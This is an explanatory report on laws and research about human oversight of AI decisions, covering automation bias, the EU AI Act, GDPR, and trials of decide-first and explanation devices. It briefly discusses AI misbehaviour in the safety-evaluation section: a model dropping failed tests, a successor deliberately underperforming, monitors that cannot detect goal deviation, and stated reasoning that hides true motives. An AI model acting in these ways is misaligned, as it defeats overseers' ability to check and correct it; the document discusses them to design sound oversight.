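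A provider could reduce overreliance by making officers doubt every output, but they would then reject correct ones too, which would harm the deployer and the people it makes decisions about. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the psychological term for distrusting an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred tolerating human mistakes to letting decisions shift to machines. That would be a defensible choice about autonomy, but it could make decisions less accurate.

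It may also be unclear whether the reviewer made a mistake. In one of their examples, a provider treats hiring as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. An AI selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A reviewer who accepts this result may have deferred to the AI, or may have decided that the selection was fair because inviting one more woman would have closed the gap. EU discrimination law does not require the reviewer to apply the provider's 80% threshold.

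The Act also lets providers classify some systems in listed areas as not high-risk, for example if a system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may still over-rely on such a system, and Article 14 would not apply to it. The Act narrows this gap by always treating a system in these areas as high-risk if it profiles individuals, as the benefits model probably does.

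Their main proposal is that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. A company would then have to update its measures as the evidence improved. This could work better than writing one psychological theory into a statute, though unsettled research would give companies little certainty about what to do.

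### Reserving the decision for a profession

A legislature can also prohibit delegation directly by naming who must decide. California's 2024 Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) does this for health insurance. Insurers often refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. Under the Act, an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on that ground. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

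The rule forbids software to refuse treatment but not to approve it. This difference makes sense if a wrongful refusal does more harm than an unnecessary payment. The Act also lists what the reviewer must consider, so a doctor who signs a refusal without looking at the patient's history breaks the rule even if the refusal was medically correct.

Such detail matters because a rule that requires only a doctor's signature would allow reviews too short for the doctor to read the patient's medical history. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

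Article 15 of Italy's 2025 law on AI (Law 132/2025) requires that, when courts use AI, the judge still make every decision on interpreting and applying the law, evaluating facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. A judge who let an AI tool decide which witness was credible would break this rule, even if the judge then wrote the judgment alone. The rule addresses the danger in Anthropic's trial with data analysts, where the agent influenced the recommendation mainly through earlier choices.

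But Article 15 does not say how a judge must show that they made these decisions, and it sets no specific penalty. A party can appeal against poor reasoning, but a judge can adopt an AI's well-written reasoning as easily as its verdict. Outcomes are little help either because, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, there is no standard outside legal procedure for establishing that a judicial decision was correct.

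Military policy uses similar language with even less detail. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define how much judgment is appropriate or require a person to approve each strike.

### Proving that 200 approvals were not reviews

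The same conduct would break only some of these rules. The table shows how each one applies to the officer's record, with an insurance doctor or a judge in the officer's place where the rule requires it.

| Rule | When the record would be a breach | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The approvals have no real influence on the results, and no exception applies | A fresh review of approved flags, time stamps, the officer's actual authority |
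| UK law after the 2025 reform | Nobody is meaningfully involved, and claimants do not get the safeguards | The same, plus what the office told claimants |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The design prevents effective oversight, or the office does not give the officer enough training, authority or support | Design documents, staffing and training records, logs |
| California's insurance law | The doctor refuses treatment without considering the patient's history and circumstances | Records of which files the doctor opened, and for how long |
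| Italy's rule for judges | The judge lets an AI settle a reserved question | Drafts or AI logs, if anyone can obtain them |

A claimant could prove little alone, because a single refusal letter looks the same whether or not the officer read the file. Laux and Ruschemeier think that one decision will rarely be enough to prove automation bias, and that recreating the office's conditions in an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine what the office told its reviewers and look for signs of inattention in the time stamps.

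A regulator with access to the files could do better. Suppose the officer approves 4,000 flags over 20 working days and changes none. Experts then re-examine a random sample of 300 for the regulator and find that 15 (5%) were wrong. If 5% of all the flags were wrong, an officer who caught only one error in 50 would be expected to change about four flags, and the chance of changing none would be less than 2%. The regulator could therefore conclude that the officer was hardly checking. If the experts found no wrong flags in the sample, the same record would be compatible with careful review.

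This calculation does not show why the officer changed nothing. The officer may have trusted the model, stopped reading, or feared a supervisor's reaction. The reason matters little under Article 22, because the claimants' results were the same regardless. It matters more under the AI Act, where a confusing screen would suggest that the provider was responsible, and an unwritten ban on overrides would suggest that the office was.

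The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, so the office cannot simply wait for claimants to prove that it does not comply. But claimants have a right to an explanation of the logic behind a decision only if the decision is automated, so an office that insists a person decided can withhold information that might help show otherwise. The EDPS suggests that organisations should presume a system is operating autonomously where operators rely heavily on its recommendations. It offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

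The logs the AI Act requires are useful but incomplete. A fraud model's automatic log may record each flag and when the model produced it, but not whether the officer opened the claimant's bank statement. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short if a case reaches court years later. Complying with the AI Act would not necessarily protect the office under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can still be automated under Article 22 even if the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties, because the court in SCHUFA considered the whole process.

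*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* describes possible tests for the AI Act, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the officer has had training and that the screen has an override button. An experiment could include flags that the testers know are wrong, to see whether the officer ever overrides them.

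### Does the law ask for something people cannot do?

Ben Green, who co-wrote the bail study *Disparate Interactions*, argues that better enforcement would not fix such laws. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they rely on reviewers for tasks that research suggests people cannot do reliably, such as noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes. Adding a reviewer then makes a flawed system easier to defend. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

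Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The benefits office might test its officers on 2,000 old cases that include 100 flags known to be wrong. If the officers caught only five of the 100 at the planned speed, the office could not present them as a safeguard. It would have to give them fewer cases, improve the model or abandon it.

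The evidence supports Green's doubts about many arrangements, but not the claim that people can never oversee algorithms well. Child-welfare staff disregarded many wrong scores, and about a tenth of the bail judges made better decisions than their algorithm. Green's proposal allows for these cases because it would permit human oversight where a test shows that it helps. But a successful test before launch may not predict how officers will behave after years of using a mostly reliable system, so an agency would need to repeat the test. The agency should also test officers without the algorithm, since rejecting a flawed system does little good if unaided officers make more mistakes.

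Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, also worries that the reviewer will take the blame, as a "liability sponge". After the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin would use negligence law to make the organisations responsible. American courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent:

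B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose the benefits office could hire three more officers for €600 a day, so that each officer would handle 50 flags instead of 200. If this prevented eight wrongful refusals a day, each costing a claimant €150 on average, the office would avoid €1,200 of harm a day, so it would be negligent not to hire them.

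The formula is less helpful when nobody knows what effective checking would involve. Htin gives the example of a medical AI that detects tumours from patterns people cannot see, so doctors could not verify its findings directly however hard they tried. Htin therefore proposes requiring deployers to design the reviewer's job around human abilities, and developers to show that they followed recognised safety standards. Courts could then examine more than the reviewer's last decision. But an organisation could follow a standard closely and still have reviewers who catch nothing, a problem that Green's evidence requirement is meant to prevent.

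### Looking beyond the individual reviewer

Green, Htin and the AI Act all focus on what a reviewer can do when facing a system. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight policies often fail to prevent harm but thinks this focus is too narrow. Banks builds on sociological research that treats expertise as something people develop and maintain by working with others, rather than as a fixed individual skill. On this relational account, a reviewer's ability to oversee an AI system depends on their relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people their decisions affect.

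AI can weaken these relationships. An officer who receives a precise risk score may stop asking colleagues about difficult cases. A chatbot may also be more agreeable than a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted the models that did this. Reviewers may then become less used to criticism, even though they must disagree with a system, and sometimes with a manager, to catch errors.

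The officer with 200 flags a day has 144 seconds per case and no time to consult anyone. If the developers never hear about wrong flags, they cannot correct the model, and if claimants cannot reach the officer, nobody will explain that the suspicious deposit was a loan from a parent. Adding a second officer under the same conditions would not help much, but a weekly meeting about disputed cases, with one of the developers present, might help.

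This partly answers Green's criticism, because experiments on people working alone may underestimate what they could do with colleagues who challenge them and claimants who supply missing facts. But relationships can also encourage deference, as in Polish job centres where managers discouraged clerks from overriding the computed profile. Banks does not measure how much decisions would improve with better relationships, so an agency following this account would still need the kind of evidence Green wants.

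Good working relationships are also difficult to write into law, since a statute can require an override button more easily than a colleague who is willing to argue. The most practical legal support may be the claimant's right to state their view and contest a decision, which brings their knowledge into the process. This right cannot replace review by the office, because people who do not know their rights or cannot wait months for their money may never appeal.

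## Principles that reserve judgment to people

Organisations can adopt stricter rules than the law imposes on them. One such rule, which can be called the govern-not-trust principle, applies to decisions that need evaluative judgment and has four parts:

- The system's output is a proposal, and it takes effect only after someone has tested it against evidence from outside the system.
- The system's own confidence or explanation is not evidence for the proposal.
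- A named person sets the standard beforehand and gives the verdict.
- That person records the grounds in enough detail for someone else to check them.

Reviewers may still use a system's confidence. If people have compared its confidence scores with actual outcomes, as Jain and colleagues did with their fact-checking assistant, the comparison is outside evidence of how reliable a high score is. An explanation can also direct a reviewer to a log entry or a published paper, but that source, rather than the explanation, then supports the verdict.

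### A model that drafts its successor's safety evaluation

Suppose an AI company uses its current model to draft the safety evaluation of the next one because it can process thousands of test logs overnight. The company trained both models in similar ways, so they may share blind spots.

The evaluation starts with the choice of tests. The model may search past incident reports, propose tests and write them. The team may not assume that the model's list is complete, because the results won't reveal a danger that the list left out. The team can estimate how many dangers are missing by first drawing up its own list. Suppose the people list 40 dangers and the model lists 60, with 30 in common, so the two lists cover 70. The people found half of the dangers on the model's list. If they also found half of all the dangers that exist, there are 80, and ten are on neither list. The true number is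 probably higher, because people and a model that draw on the same publications will tend to miss the same things.

Before the tests begin, the named person, here the head of safety, writes down which results would block the release. The limit might be two successful break-ins across 50 simulated computer networks. A head of safety who waited for the results would be tempted to choose a limit that the successor had already met.

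The team can hand most of the work of running the tests to the model. The model may start the runs, repair crashed software and score answers against a key. If the successor fails a test, the model may not drop that test for being badly designed, because that would change the standard.

People still need to check the model's work at intervals. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, a paper on overseeing autonomous systems, give a formula for how far apart the checks can be. Let p be the minimum probability that a step is correct when all earlier steps were, and τ the required probability that a whole stretch of steps is free of errors. The longest stretch that people can leave unchecked is:

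L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

If each step is 99% reliable and the target is 90%, someone should check after every 10 steps. At 99.9% reliability, a check every 105 steps is enough. The formula depends on a good estimate of each step's reliability. Li and colleagues also want a check before any serious irreversible action, which here would include deleting the raw results.

Summarising the results involves more judgment than it seems to. Suppose the successor broke into none of the networks. It may have lacked the skill, or a faulty connection may have cut it off, but the summary could read "no sign of dangerous ability" in either case. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if two runs leave the same record but the system kept to its authorised goal in only one, a monitor that reads only the record must be wrong about one of them, because it gives the same answer for both. Adding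 monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

Someone therefore has to read the raw logs, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing with an agent's own summaries. But even the logs may look the same whether the successor was unable to break in or deliberately underperformed, so the team needs further evidence, such as how the successor performs after extra training on this kind of task.

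The model may set out the arguments for and against release and point to the most important results. It may not give the verdict, and its recommendation cannot appear among the grounds for the decision. The head of safety compares the checked results with the limits, decides, and records what would have reversed the decision. If the successor met the limits but broke into one network, the head of safety would still have to judge whether that was a fluke or a warning. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody should oversee an output if they benefit from its approval, which would rule out a head of safety whose bonus depends on the launch date.

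### Why the verdict should belong to a person

Li and colleagues use "anchor" for the point where outside information or human-authorised standards enter a system. They conclude that human judgment is "ineliminable" in setting and revising those standards. Their proof about monitors does not establish this, because the information a monitor lacks need not come from a person. In their example, a monitor cannot determine from a paper's bibliography alone whether a cited work exists, but software can settle this by searching the published literature.

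They base their case for human oversight on authority instead. They consider only systems meant to serve human purposes and argue that the person or institution responsible for such a system must keep the power to set and revise its goals. They acknowledge that their framework cannot show whether those goals are legitimate.

On this view, the amount of human involvement depends on the work. Where software can check every output against a specification, as with mathematical proofs, people may need to review only the specification and the checking software. For a research agenda or a policy goal, AI can analyse and advise while the responsible person decides. A safety-critical engineering release needs a human signature if the governing rules require someone to answer for it, and the signer needs enough evidence, time and power to refuse. One project can include all three kinds of work, as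 the successor's evaluation does.

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that AI research agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible, so the scientists who use them must oversee the work, disclose the agents' contribution and answer questions about it. This supports naming the person who gives the verdict, although naming them doesn't improve their judgment and may only settle who takes the blame.

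Scientists differ on how much work to delegate to AI. The research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026). Many were happy to delegate data processing, coding and administrative work. Several checked AI answers against the original publications, because they worried about subtle mistakes and about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. They also wanted it to be clear who verifies AI-assisted findings and takes responsibility for them.

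Some of the reasons scientists gave in Ai2's interviews for limiting AI use would apply even if the AI made no mistakes. One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach, and another scientist questioned whether a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing. The scientists drew no single boundary for acceptable use, according to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026). They came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, so their views may not be typical.

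### What developers owe to reviewers

A rule that names a responsible person is unfair if that person has no practical way to check the system. Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies leave users almost all the burden of overseeing agents and tell them to double-check outputs without giving them the means to do it well. They want developers to build agents that ask for the user's own view before showing a recommendation, require explicit verification before consequential steps, and offer alternatives instead of a single plan to accept or reject. An agent could also ask users at important moments what evidence would change their minds.

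Organisations that use agents would also have a duty to plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, have reviewers regularly do the work without AI, and remove productivity targets that discourage careful review. Mitchell and colleagues accept that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of reviewing well.

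They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, which is much harder to follow. Their proposals draw on earlier research, but they did not test the proposals together.

### A queue that may not reject anyone

Some rules restrict only the more harmful kind of decision. In *AllotNet*, a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid, Nowak (2026) states that a system may build a queue for people to review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The software ranks households, predicts outcomes and plans within a budget. A person decides how much each criterion counts, can veto the result, and can find out why a household ranks where it does. Nowak's reason is that technology can change aid work quickly where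 a mistake means a wasted trip, but must change it slowly where a mistake deprives someone of aid.

Nowak accepts software in these decisions because no manual method can set priorities on this scale with current budgets. Official aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in 2025, and the UN's humanitarian overview for 2026 counts 239 million people in need.

But if a queue contains 5,000 households and the money runs out after 1,000, the ranking in effect rejects the other 4,000 unless someone looks further down the list. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest households and missed 53% of those eligible. The government's geographic alternatives would have missed 55–67%, so dropping the software would not have solved the problem. Reviewers could examine a random sample from below the cut-off to estimate how many households the ranking had wrongly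 placed there. Nowak tested the ranking model mainly on an invented population and has not yet trained it on real decisions. Its scores agreed well with a standard measure of food consumption in three of four real household surveys and weakly in the fourth, but this is limited evidence because the scores are partly based on that measure.

### Why the power to stop a model is not enough

The main rules in Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* apply to the model instead of the reviewer. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company released the 37-page code in September 2026 and means it to guide its models from 2027.

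Such rules make oversight possible because a reviewer can see that a model has abandoned a task, but may never notice that it has worked around a rule. Someone still has to judge when to stop the model. In the worked case, the company's model could obey every command to stop, and the company could still release a dangerous successor because everyone accepted the model's summary and nobody saw a reason to intervene.

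Li and colleagues cite a mathematical model of this, the Off-Switch Game. In the model, a robot that is unsure whether its action serves a person's goal does better to let the person switch it off, if the person judges correctly. Suppose 80% of a system's proposed actions gain 10 units each and the other 20% lose 30. Carrying out all of them gains 2 units per action on average. A person who stops only the harmful ones, and all of them, raises the average to 8. With the same off switch, a person who approves everything leaves the average at 2, and one who stops a random fifth of the actions lowers it to 1.6.

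### Grading authority by outside evidence

The main alternative to reserving judgments for people is to give a system more authority as evidence of its reliability accumulates. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, takes lessons from American administrative law. Agencies know more about their fields than the legislators and judges who oversee them, and they may drift from their original purpose. When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to follow and be especially explicit about questions of major importance. Judges often cannot tell whether an agency's decision was right, but they can check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than ones invented afterwards.

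Caputo applies these lessons to AI safety. With clear guidance, an AI could work out the threshold at which a company must do a full risk evaluation, although an accountable person might still have to accept or reject that threshold. An AI could also decide how to divide limited resources for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). It would have to explain its choices, but only very large shifts would need human approval. Govern-not-trust is stricter, because the choice of where to look for dangers affects what the head of safety will know when deciding on the release.

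The comparison with agencies is weakest when it comes to reasons. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which an agent's stated reasoning did not reflect what drove its actions, so requiring a model to give reasons may not reveal the true ones. Caputo hopes studying models' internal workings and monitoring their written reasoning could eventually reveal more about their reasons than courts can learn about those of officials.

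Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, expresses graded authority as a formula. The organisation combines the AI's recommendation with a reference recommendation from a process it has already validated:

action taken = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The weight α is the AI's share of authority, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Suppose the AI recommends spending 700 of 1,000 red-teaming hours on cyberattacks, while the team's established method gives 400. If α is 0.2, the team spends 460 hours. If outside tests later show that the AI's recommendations are reliable, α might rise to 0.6, and the team would spend 580.

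Dixon's method chooses the weight α that should work best over a series of decisions, based on the AI's validated record, the uncertainty about current conditions and the consequences of a mistake. The AI also reports its confidence, but the method is designed so that a change in confidence alone has little influence. In simulations, the method scored higher on Dixon's measure of good governance than five simpler policies when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was consistently poor, a policy that moved quickly back to the reference did better. The formula needs a validated reference, which may not exist for a new kind of danger, and it suits quantities such as hours better than a yes-or-no decision about whether to release a model.

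A system's record can also be misleading if people have been correcting its work. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. In one example, a system is right 66.7% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so the finished work is right 90% of the time. An organisation that relied on the 90% figure might remove the reviewers, and accuracy would fall to 66.7%. Azevedo therefore argues that a system's authority should depend on its accuracy before correction.

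*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes relaxing oversight as an agent's validated behaviour improves, though people might still have to authorise high-risk or low-confidence actions. Using confidence to decide which actions people review is safe only if someone has tested it against outcomes, since confident mistakes would otherwise escape review.

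Supporters of graded authority and of govern-not-trust agree that a system's own assurances don't earn it authority, but disagree about whether it may give the verdict once its record is good enough. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that being better at detecting errors does not give an AI legitimate authority to decide what to do about them. One reason the paper gives is that people could not audit the AI's decisions, and the power to correct them would be concentrated among its developers and operators.

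The argument for reserving judgment to people is strongest where people disagree about aims. For a repeated decision with measurable results, such as which of 10,000 test logs to examine first, a good record is a strong reason to delegate. Release decisions are too rare to produce such a record. Even if a model's advice had been right on all of 20 past releases, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

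### Can the rule handle the volume of work?

AI now produces more work than people can examine closely. Li and colleagues cite Google's statement that AI generates 75% of its new code, which engineers then approve. Azevedo gives a formula for how much of a system's output people must review to reach a given standard. If the system is right at a rate σ, reviewers catch a share c of the errors they see, and the finished work must be right at a rate q, they must review at least this share:

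(q − σ) / ((1 − σ) × c)

Suppose the target is 99% accuracy and reviewers catch 80% of errors. If the system is right 95% of the time, people have to review every output to meet the target. At 98%, they have to review 62.5% of outputs, and at 99% they don't have to review any. If the system is right only 90% of the time, reviewing every output would raise accuracy to just 98%, so the organisation would need a better system, better reviewers or a lower target. The formula leaves out correct outputs that reviewers mistakenly change, so it may overstate how effective review is.

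Under govern-not-trust, software can apply a standard that a person has set, so a person need not examine every output. The head of safety in the worked case might set 30 limits and have people check samples from 100,000 test runs. The objection is stronger where every case needs its own judgment, such as whether to refuse someone a benefit. An office without enough reviewers for those cases must find more staff, take on fewer cases or admit that the system decides.

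### Does it encourage people to pretend?

Many offices will be tempted to do none of these and falsely claim that a person reviewed the case. Requiring a human verdict gives busy reviewers a reason to sign verdicts they haven't reached. Graded authority has an advantage here because an office can say openly that the system decides certain cases.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers document their reasons for agreeing with a system as well as for disagreeing, and that organisations audit a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. But reviewers can copy the system's explanation, and most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial justified their choices with arguments the agent had made. Their recorded reasons should therefore include something they checked outside the system's account, such as a raw log, so that an auditor can check it too. Even this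 will achieve little if overriding the system makes reviewers miss their targets. *Data Governance* also recommends that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career.

### Where does a task become a judgment?

Tasks are hard to separate from judgments, and the boundary changes over time. In Anthropic's trial, choosing how to average the farms looked like routine analysis, but it could change the recommendation. Work that needs judgment today may become routine once someone writes a reliable test for it, so a fixed list of decisions reserved for people would soon be out of date.

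Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, proposes a test for delegating research to AI that would apply even if AI outperformed people. Scientists may delegate a task if the scientific community can still explain, defend and contest the results, and keeps the skills to do so. Accountable people must also continue to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. Under this test, the safety team could let a model run its statistics however capable the model became, but could not rely on an analysis that nobody could defend.

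People will still disagree about how to apply the test, since almost any choice in an analysis can affect what a finding means. Someone has to decide which choices to reserve for people in each project, and reconsider that decision as the work changes. Administrative law suggests that the system should not be the one to decide. American courts used to defer to agencies' interpretations of the laws that gave them their powers, but, as Caputo describes, the Supreme Court decided that this left agencies with too much autonomy and too little oversight. By the same reasoning, a model could propose that a decision has become routine enough to delegate, but a person would have to agree before the model took it over.

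## Trials of devices meant to keep the reviewer independent

A rule that requires a person to make the decision achieves little if that person simply adopts the system's answer. Designers have proposed several devices to prevent this, such as temporarily hiding the answer or planting errors for the reviewer to find. Researchers have tested some of these in controlled trials, but others are supported mostly by argument.

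### Deciding before seeing the answer

A decide-first rule requires reviewers to examine the evidence before the system's verdict can sway them. It is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means using design features to make people think before they can continue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces cognitive forcing to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" interrupt hasty conclusions.

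An influential early trial had encouraging results. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing it, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

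When the AI was wrong, people who faced one of these three obstacles followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the other group. But people with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals, so the obstacles recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. None of the three worked significantly better than the others.

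Over all the meals, people with an obstacle were about as accurate as those without one (57% against 56%). This implies that they were slightly less accurate when the AI was right (roughly 67% against 72%). That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the obstacles would lower overall accuracy with any AI that was wrong in less than about a fifth of cases.

Participants found the designs with obstacles more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an office that chooses the design its staff prefer may catch fewer errors.

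### Doctors and a failing AI

A more recent trial with medical staff found no benefit from deciding first. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students, all of whom they call physicians, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its recommendations so that they became less accurate during the trial. The recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

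Half of the participants judged each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their verdict. The other half saw the recommendation first. Average final accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could be defined as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do at least as well as the person alone. In the first block, the participants did worse than the AI they were overseeing. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than the decide-first group had done before seeing the AI's recommendations, so no block met both standards.

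In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, the decide-first group scored 52% and the other group 65%. There were only two possible answers, so the decide-first group accepted almost half of the wrong recommendations. The gap is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, because the scores varied so much that a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from −2 to 27 points. But it is good evidence that deciding first gave no large benefit in that block.

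After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the AI's decline unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable, including eight from the decide-first group.

The decide-first group's initial verdicts stayed about equally accurate throughout, but participants lost confidence in them faster than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. In Anthropic's trial, data analysts often dropped views they had already stated.

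Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Many participants were still in training, although experience did not affect the results. Participants worked in a laboratory without a patient or other clinical information, and the AI's reliability always fell quickly and in the same order. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the image of a different recording as an extra warning sign, so they cannot tell how much of that block's result came from the mismatch. In practice, malfunctions may be subtler and doctors more tired and rushed.

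Other trials cast doubt on these devices too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates before seeing an AI's, then moved about halfway towards it on average. An expert who first estimated 30% and then saw 50% would typically settle near 40%. Moving halfway is reasonable if the AI is about as accurate as the expert, but the experts moved towards its advice whether this made their estimates better or worse. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting users from manipulative chatbots, cites a trial by Vejandla and colleagues in which three forcing devices failed to help 373 people judge the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies.

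A decide-first rule can still be useful because it leaves a record of what reviewers thought before they saw the system's answer. In the last three blocks of the heart-sound trial, the first verdicts were more accurate than the final ones. Comparing first verdicts with the AI's answers can also expose a malfunction. Suppose doctors alone are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they will disagree with it in 26% of cases. They will disagree in 50% of cases if its accuracy falls to 50%, and in 80% if it falls to zero. A doctor may not notice this rise, but someone who monitors the records of many doctors would. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect malfunctions than doctors who treat patients under time pressure.

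### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations are meant to reduce deference by letting the reviewer check the system's reasoning. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), with 731 people, which found that explanations reduce overreliance only when checking is easier than doing the task. The studies used mazes. A large maze is hard to solve, but if the AI marks its route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. In a small maze, the marked route saves little effort.

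Many explanations are harder for the reviewer to check. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which explanations did not reliably stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them more likely to do so. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites a finding that explanations lead users to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers. These findings fit the MIT Solve experiment, where a written rationale made screeners more likely to follow the AI when it rejected proposals on subjective grounds.

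The effect may depend on what the reader already knows. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Doctors did not show this pattern, probably because they could compare the explanation with what they saw on the skin.

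An uncertainty display shows how confident the system is in each output, so that reviewers know which ones to check closely. Jovchevski and colleagues cite earlier research in which automation bias tended to be stronger when users lacked this information about individual cases. The doctors who saw accuracy ratings next to ChatGPT's recommendations scored higher, which fits that finding. But in the meal experiment, participants who saw the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low did no better than those who saw only its explanation.

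Displaying the system's confidence can help only if its confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. Suppose the system marks 1,000 of 10,000 outputs as uncertain, and these include 300 of its 500 errors. A reviewer who checks only the marked outputs and catches 80% of their errors finds 240 errors with a tenth of the work. The other 200 errors have high confidence scores, and a reviewer who skips high-scoring outputs will miss them all.

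One possible remedy for automation bias, listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is to help users form accurate expectations of a system's performance. Those expectations need regular updating. In the heart-sound trial, the 96% figure described the AI's supposed past performance and became more misleading with every block.

### Questions and contrary evidence

Reflection machines are tools that ask the reviewer questions without giving an answer. Jovchevski and colleagues describe versions for medicine that ask why the system made a recommendation, whether another interpretation is possible and what the system may have overlooked. They argue that reviewers are less likely to defer to these tools than to other AI, because the tools don't present facts or verdicts to adopt. But the choice of questions also influences the reviewer. If the tool never asks about a claimant's tenancy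 agreement, the officer reviewing the claim may not think to consider it.

Jovchevski and colleagues did not test reflection machines, but Ghosh and colleagues tested simpler questions of the kind these machines pose. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions. A plan for summarizing product reviews, for example, might assume that all the reviews concern the same version of the product. A second group considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

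The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not make the work more mentally demanding. Asking both kinds of question may have been no better, or even worse. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so their opinions were again a poor guide to which device worked. The tasks were short and the questions were new to them, so it is unclear whether people would still answer carefully after months of use.

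Jovchevski and colleagues accept that mandatory questions can become another formality. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to the substance of each answer. They also warn that the user and the tool may adapt to each other over time until the questions no longer challenge the user. Reflection machines are unsuitable for decisions that people must make within seconds.

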